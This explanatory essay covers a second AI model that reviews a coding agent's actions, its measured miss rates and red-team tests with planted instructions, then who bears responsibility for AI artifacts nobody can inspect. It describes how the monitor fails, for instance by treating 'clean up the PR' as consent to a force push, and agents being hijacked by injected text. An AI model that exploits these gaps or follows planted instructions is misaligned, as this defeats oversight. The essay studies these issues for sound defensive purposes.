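A spending cap can't distinguish a genuine payment from a fraudulent one of the same size. Telling good actions from bad ones takes judgement, and Claude Code's auto mode gives that job to a second model. This is the reviewer that blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment where human testers rejected 13.6 per cent. Anthropic has described how a proposed action gets its decision:

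1. The software applies the user's own rules first. These can allow an action, forbid it or send it to her.
2. It lets through actions that only read, and most edits inside the project folder.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewing model, which first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the same material again and reasons before it decides.
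5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job.

The second look makes the system bearable to use. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees, the quick filter alone wrongly flagged about 850, and the second look reduced that to about 40.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations because a persuasive agent might talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could have planted instructions. As a result, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the reviewer has no way to check whether the agent looked that name up or invented it. A reviewer like this could detect that a payment went beyond what the employee had asked for,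 but it would not receive the forged invoice.

The program prompts the user for a decision when one of her own rules requires it, for instance before any push. It also starts prompting her again after repeated blocks, and auto mode resumes once she approves the action. If the agent is running unattended, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues without it. The program also blocks an action when the reviewer fails to return a decision.

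She can overrule many blocks by telling the agent that an action is fine, but she has to be specific. Anthropic gives the example of a force push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. Saying "You can force-push" doesn't lift the block unless she also names the branch. For a few actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, permission in the conversation is never enough, so she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

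The reviewer let through 17 per cent of a set of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions, and 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. Someone had written "clean up the PR", for example, and the model took that as consent to a force push. Combining the 17 per cent miss rate with the 0.4 per cent of harmless actions it blocked gives

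0.17/0.996 ≈ 0.17

By this estimate, its approval cuts the odds that an action is dangerous to about a sixth of their earlier level. In the earlier illustration, human approval cut them only to 89%. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of actions.

### Who checks the reviewer

The obvious objection to using a second AI as a reviewer is that nobody can inspect it either. If people's inability to judge the first AI's work is a good reason for a company to add a second, the company seems to need a third to judge the second, and so on, without ever reaching a reviewer that a person understands.

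People can measure how well a model reviews actions without understanding how it works, just as they can test a smoke alarm with smoke. Anthropic can give the reviewing model actions that people have already judged to be dangerous or harmless, and count its mistakes. This test doesn't need another model to check the reviewer, because people already know the right answers.

This reply shows that people could have grounds for trusting an AI reviewer, but how much trust is justified depends on the known cases, which have weaknesses. They include only 52 real dangerous actions, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 8 to 30 per cent. An employee had refused each of those actions or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any dangerous action that everybody overlooked. The figures also come from a period when the reviewer was Claude Sonnet 4.6.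 The default is now Claude Sonnet 5, which may do better, but its miss rate needs to be measured.

A company that writes its own test can tune its product to pass. Anthropic reduced this problem by bringing in Apollo Research, a safety company, to attack the reviewer. Apollo shared some successful attacks with Anthropic and withheld others. The strengthened reviewer then caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

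A perfect score also needs careful interpretation. Another company, Trajectory Labs, used planted instructions in 720 attempts to hijack Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. When a test finds no failures in n independent tries, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true failure rate at about 3/n, which here is 0.4 per cent. But the attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, and if only the scenarios count as independent, the limit is about 4 per cent. Neither limit applies to an attacker who studies this reviewer and designs a new attack for it.

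### What is left for a person

Every substitute check depends on someone having picked the right property. For the payment agent, the mistake that would hurt the company most is probably sending money to the wrong account. A hash of the sealed block won't help prevent this, but the company can require the employee to phone the supplier before new bank details take effect. She can apply that rule without reading anything the agent wrote.

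She can set the limits the same way, starting from the largest loss the company could bear. These decisions are rare and she can take her time over them, so they suit human judgement better than a hundred prompts a day.

Sampling gives her some protection against faults that nobody foresaw. She could pick 18 of the morning's 180 invoices at random and confirm each with the supplier before the agent pays. If nine invoices are forged, she has about a 62 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one is forged, her chance of finding it is 10 per cent. Sampling can therefore reveal common problems, but she still needs the limits to contain the loss from a single expensive one.

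The employee can also refuse to press Continue until somebody gives her a check that is relevant to the block. Buzzard did something similar when Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His computer ran out of memory before it could compile the code, so he told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores. If nobody can give the employee a relevant check, the company could remove the button and let its software return the block automatically. The payments would be no less safe, and the log would no longer contain meaningless approvals.

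## Who answers for an artifact nobody read

A log of meaningless approvals can still matter after something goes wrong, because each entry has a name beside it. Suppose the payment agent sends $40,000 to a thief on a morning when the employee had pressed Continue. The directors find her name in the log and say that she was responsible, which could mean several things.

### Causing, permitting, blame and liability

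In the simplest sense, a person causes a harm if it wouldn't have happened without her action. She permits it if she could have stopped it but let it happen. People blame her when they hold the harm against her, fairly or not. She is legally liable if a court can make her pay for it or punish her.

The answer differs for someone who approves an artifact and someone who passes it on. As an example of the second, suppose a developer publishes a record of her agent's work without knowing that an encrypted block in it contains a colleague's password, as some published blocks did, and a thief then recovers the password.

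| | Employee who pressed Continue | Developer who published the block |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | Yes. The agent couldn't have resumed without her click. | Yes. The thief got the password from her files. |
| Permitting | Yes. She could have pressed Discard. | Hardly. She didn't know there was anything to refuse. |
| Blame | Likely, because her name is in the log. | Likely, because her name is on the files. |
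| Legal liability | Outsiders would normally sue her employer. | It depends on what she should have known and what she had promised to keep secret. |

Employers usually have to compensate outsiders for mistakes employees make in the course of their work, so the employee could get most of the blame but little of the liability. If the company removed the button and let its software return the block, she would no longer permit anything, and the directors would have to ask who set the system up.

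### Blame that falls on the nearest person

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a complex system fails, the nearest operator can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, even though she may have had little control. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in a crucial tank. The operators relied on an indirect reading, which was wrong, and shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. An Associated Press report began by saying that the operators had turned a minor accident into a major one. It mentioned only at the end that the plant's design made it hard to control.

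Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and the crew raised the nose when they should have lowered it. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. It had done that, so the pilot was the only part of the system that could officially have failed. It is easy to reason the same way about an approval step. If the software counts as working correctly whenever it shows a prompt and waits, every bad action that follows an approval counts as the approver's mistake.

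Elish objects that public accounts of the accidents left out designers, managers and regulators, who had also shaped what happened. She doesn't claim that the operators were blameless. The pilots had enough information to recover, and the plant operators did make things worse. The cases show that such omissions can happen but not how often, and she is writing about public blame, not legal liability.

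In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had misclassified her, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Elish also gives a counterexample. The Therac-25, a 1980s radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered nothing. The public blamed the manufacturer. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had months to find it before the overdoses became public. The employee with the sealed block knows as little as those technicians did, which should protect her from blame if people understand her position. But unlike her, the technicians had no log that seemed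 to show them approving each overdose.

### When nobody seems to deserve the blame

Sometimes everyone involved has a good excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four ways in which responsibility can go missing, and the stolen $40,000 could involve most of them:

- In a culpability gap, nobody can fairly take the blame. The employee couldn't read the block, her manager couldn't foresee the forgery, and the provider's engineers had never heard of the supplier.
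- In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain their own conduct to each other. If a colleague asks the employee why she pressed Continue that morning, she has nothing to say.
- In a public accountability gap, a public body can't explain a decision to citizens. This would apply if the agent paid welfare benefits and the contractor that built it wouldn't disclose how it worked.
- In an active responsibility gap, the people who could prevent harm don't see that as their job, or lack the ability or motivation to do it.

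The last gap matters most before anything goes wrong, and a company can have it for years without noticing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large bureaucracies had such gaps long before AI, because many people each contributed a little to the result.

A gap, which leaves nobody to blame, can lead to a crumple zone, where the wrong person is blamed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite a warning that people who can't find a legitimate target for their anger may look for a scapegoat, and an approval log makes it easy to find one.

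### Can someone answer for what she could not inspect?

The employee's defence is that she had no way of knowing. Set out in steps:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she knew, or could have found out, that her action would lead to it.
2. A person who can't inspect an artifact can't find out what it will do.
3. Therefore, a person who can't inspect an artifact isn't responsible for the harm it does.

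In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody is culpable for what learning machines do, because culpability requires knowledge and nobody can predict what they will do. He concluded that society must either give up these machines or give up blaming anyone for their behaviour.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller don't find that alarming. Bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable care, and people accept this if the risk was low and fairly shared. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while its meaning for AI is disputed.

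Both premises of the employee's defence also need revising. The second is false whenever other evidence is available, such as a call from the bank about a strange payment.

The first premise excuses too much. A driver who shuts her eyes can't see that a pedestrian is crossing, but she is still responsible because she shut them. The premise needs an exception for people who are at fault for their own ignorance. With that exception, being unable to inspect the artifact isn't enough to excuse someone, and the directors have to ask why each person couldn't inspect it. The employee didn't encrypt the block or choose the provider. Her manager chose the provider and could have asked beforehand what outsiders would be able to check, so she has a much stronger excuse than he does.

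### Wilful blindness and the courier

Courts have long dealt with people who deliberately avoid learning facts. In the leading U.S. case, the Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a Hong Kong company called Pentalpha had copied a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB. Pentalpha bought the original in Hong Kong, where products usually carry no American patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him that its design was a copy. He found nothing, and Pentalpha began selling its fryer to an American retailer.

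The law in question required knowledge, and Pentalpha said it hadn't known of the patent. The Court held that ignoring a known risk isn't enough to count as knowledge, but that wilful blindness is. It has two parts:

1. The defendant believes there is a high probability that some fact exists.
2. The defendant takes deliberate action to avoid learning of it.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), the US Supreme Court had never before accepted wilful blindness as a substitute for actual knowledge.

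The employee ordinarily meets neither part of the test, because she has no particular reason to suspect the block and did nothing to make it unreadable. She would come much closer to meeting it if she thought the agent was probably paying forged invoices and asked the bank to stop sending her alerts. A manager would resemble Pentalpha if he hired a security auditor and concealed complaints that suppliers had already made to him.

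A courier who agrees not to look is a harder case. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who had accepted $100 to drive a stranger's car from Mexico to the United States. He knew the car had a secret compartment but didn't find out that it held 110 pounds of marijuana. A postal worker also carries parcels without opening them, but she has no special reason to suspect any one of them, and her customers have a good claim to privacy.

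The developer who published the password is more like the postal worker, at least until someone warns her what such blocks can contain. People who paste coded messages between chatbots may be more like the driver if they suspect the messages do harm and still choose not to decode them.

Anthony Kennedy dissented in *Jewell* as an appeals judge and in *Global-Tech* as a Supreme Court justice. In *Global-Tech* he doubted that wilful blindness is always as bad as knowledge, and suggested that it may depend on the person's reasons for staying blind. Similarly, a company might accept encrypted reasoning because it comes with the best model, or because the company wants to be able to say that it never saw anything. The company can't read the reasoning in either case, but it has tried to escape responsibility only in the second.

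Someone who wasn't wilfully blind may still be liable for recklessness or negligence. As the U.S. Supreme Court explains, a reckless person knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and a negligent one should have known of it but didn't. Most civil claims over a lost $40,000 would need only negligence. The Court also cited its 1899 decision about a bank officer who certified cheques without enough money behind them, which said his violation would be wilful if he "purposely keeps himself in ignorance" of the customer's balance. Unlike someone approving an AI artifact they cannot inspect, the officer could have checked the ledger.

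### Patients, doctors and reasonable trust

A patient can validly consent to an operation without knowing how the surgeon will join two blood vessels, as long as she knows the main risks and the alternatives. By consenting, she permits the surgeon to operate and accepts the risks he has described, but she doesn't become responsible if he operates carelessly.

The comparison supports the employee in one respect, since permitting something doesn't mean answering for how someone else does it. But the patient mostly risks her own body, whereas the employee's click risks other people's money. The patient has also heard about the risks from someone who understands them. If nobody has told the employee what could be wrong with a block, her click is more like signing a blank consent form.

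Trusting the surgeon can be rational. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that a person can have good reason to believe something without the evidence for it, if she has good reason to think that someone else has the evidence. He also says that a layman who insists on thinking for himself will often end up with worse beliefs. For instance, a patient whose doctors disagree shouldn't read up on the illness and make her own diagnosis.

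He says a layman can reasonably refuse to defer if the expert has an interest in the outcome, is acting in bad faith or is covering for colleagues. These grounds matter more for laymen than for fellow experts, who can test the argument itself. He also says a chain of trust has to end "with someone who possesses the necessary evidence". The employee may trust her manager, who trusts the provider, but someone at the end of the chain must have examined whatever the belief is about.

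People who approve or pass on a block ultimately rely on the provider, whose software checks that the block is genuine and unaltered. But there may be nobody who has checked whether it contains a plan to pay a forged invoice. If the provider has kept neither the block nor any finding about it, each person who assumes it contains no such plan is relying on someone else who never read it.

The evidence can also be spread over many people. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment, and suggests that perhaps only the group knows the result. A company could make the same claim about a million lines of code if different people had checked different parts, but not if each of them had assumed that the others did the checking.

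### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna signed decisions in bulk although they could have read the files. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending ten minutes on each file would have taken 50,000 hours, which is about 144 doctors working full time for the two months.

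Cigna's PXDX system, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, compared each test or procedure with the patient's diagnosis and flagged any pair that wasn't on the company's list. Doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, according to former employees. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared. One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, rejected 121,000 claims in two months.

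Dopke's signature was on a letter telling Nick van Terheyden, a physician, that his $350 vitamin D test had not been medically necessary. The test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the records and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

In Hardwig's terms, the letter looked like the end of a chain of trust, but on this account nobody who signed the first denial had the evidence about this patient. The people who wrote the list knew something about vitamin D tests in general. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal, so few would have exposed the problem.

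Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and it disputed that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said no patient was denied care, because the reviews took place after treatment. Maryland's insurance regulator said doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it hard to comply with state law.

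Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse the company of denying thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* reports that Cigna called the suit baseless and said that only a small subset of services goes through PXDX.

In March 2025 a federal judge in California let the suit proceed in part. He dismissed the claims for denied benefits but allowed the patients to rewrite them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). He also accepted that three of the patients lacked standing to challenge PXDX, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

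A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) records that another patient left the case on 12 August 2026, leaving two. A second filing that month, also titled *Joint Stipulation* (2026), shows that Cigna had by then produced nearly 2.1 million pages and that both sides were still gathering evidence. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

The patients in California are suing Cigna companies for money, not the doctors whose names were in the press and on the letters. Cigna designed the process and counted the doctors' clicks. The doctors have a weaker excuse than the employee with the sealed block, because they were trained to judge the claims and could have opened the files. But a doctor who spent ten minutes on each file would have scored very badly on Cigna's scorecard.

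### How law and contracts divide the duties

The EU's AI Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The provider has to make oversight possible and explain the system's limits. Under Article 26, the deployer has to:

- follow the provider's instructions,
- give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support,
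- monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the provider if it seems dangerous, and
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

These duties have the same postponed dates as Article 14. The employee has no duties under this article, so if her company gave her a button and no way to judge the block, the company would be in breach. Companies that supply general-purpose models must already document the models' capabilities and limits for businesses that build on them, but the Act doesn't expressly require them to hand over a model's reasoning.

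A new EU directive on product liability covers software sold from 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. If a court orders the defendant to disclose relevant evidence and it fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. That could make it expensive for a provider to withhold sealed reasoning. But the directive covers harms to individuals, such as injury, property damage and loss of personal data, so it wouldn't help the company recover its $40,000.

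The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so much depends on state law. Nearly all states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two companies' software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what it did. In California, since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. Another California law requires a licensed professional who denies a claim on medical grounds to consider the patient's own history, which would be hard to reconcile with signing denials in batches without opening the files.

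Contracts settle much of the rest between the provider and its business customers. In 2025, Anthropic's commercial terms made the customer responsible for deciding whether outputs suited its purpose and whether a person should review them. They also capped liability, with some exceptions, at the previous twelve months' fees. If the company had paid $12,000 in that time, it would bear at least $28,000 of its loss even if the provider was at fault. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers, deployers and users should share the work of oversight, but that nearly all of it falls on users, who mostly lack the tools for it.

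### Whoever can open it, or whoever chose to use it

One proposal is to make whoever can open the artifact responsible for it. The provider holds the key, so it can look for problems that no customer can see, and one improvement to its monitoring protects every customer. The provider also chose to keep the reasoning secret and benefits from the secrecy, so it seems unfair to leave the customer to answer for the contents.

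Giving the duty to inspect to whoever can read the artifact works less well for latent vectors and large codebases than for encrypted state. Nobody can read a latent vector, so nobody would have the duty. Any programmer can open a million lines of code, so the duty would fall on far too many people. Even with encrypted state, a strict duty to inspect would push providers to keep and read data that many customers want them to delete.

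The alternative is to keep the duty on the organisation that chose to use the artifact. It gets the benefit, knows its own suppliers and decides how much the agent can spend. People harmed by the agent can also identify the organisation, but they may never learn which model was involved. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave them wrong information about a fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes also has a reason to demand better checks before it signs a contract.

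The weakness of this view is that the choice can be very limited. If every good model comes with encrypted reasoning, a small firm can only accept that or do without a good model. Managers can also pass the responsibility down to the employee who approves the artifact, even if that employee had no say in choosing the model.

A rule from American negligence law helps to divide the work. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is careless if she omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. With a burden B, a probability P and a loss L, she should take the precaution if

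B < P × L

Suppose that one change of bank details in a hundred is fraudulent and would cost the company $40,000. The expected loss is $400 per change, and a phone call to the supplier costs perhaps $10. If the call catches nearly every fraud, the company is careless to skip it. An engineer at the provider might spend $50 worth of time reading the agent's reasoning about the same change. She doesn't know the supplier, so suppose she would catch only one fraud in a hundred, which would prevent $4 of expected loss.

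The provider is better placed than the customer to catch an attack that looks the same at every customer. Suppose one block in 10,000 shows the agent obeying instructions planted in an email, again with $40,000 at stake, and an automatic scan catches half of these. The scan prevents $2 of expected loss per block and may cost less than a cent, but no customer can run it without the key.

On these figures, the provider has a duty to scan the artifact because it can open it, but the company still has a duty to phone. The employee who presses the button has neither duty unless the company makes the phone calls part of her job. If it doesn't, it could at least log that she "resumed" the agent, since "approved" suggests she judged something.
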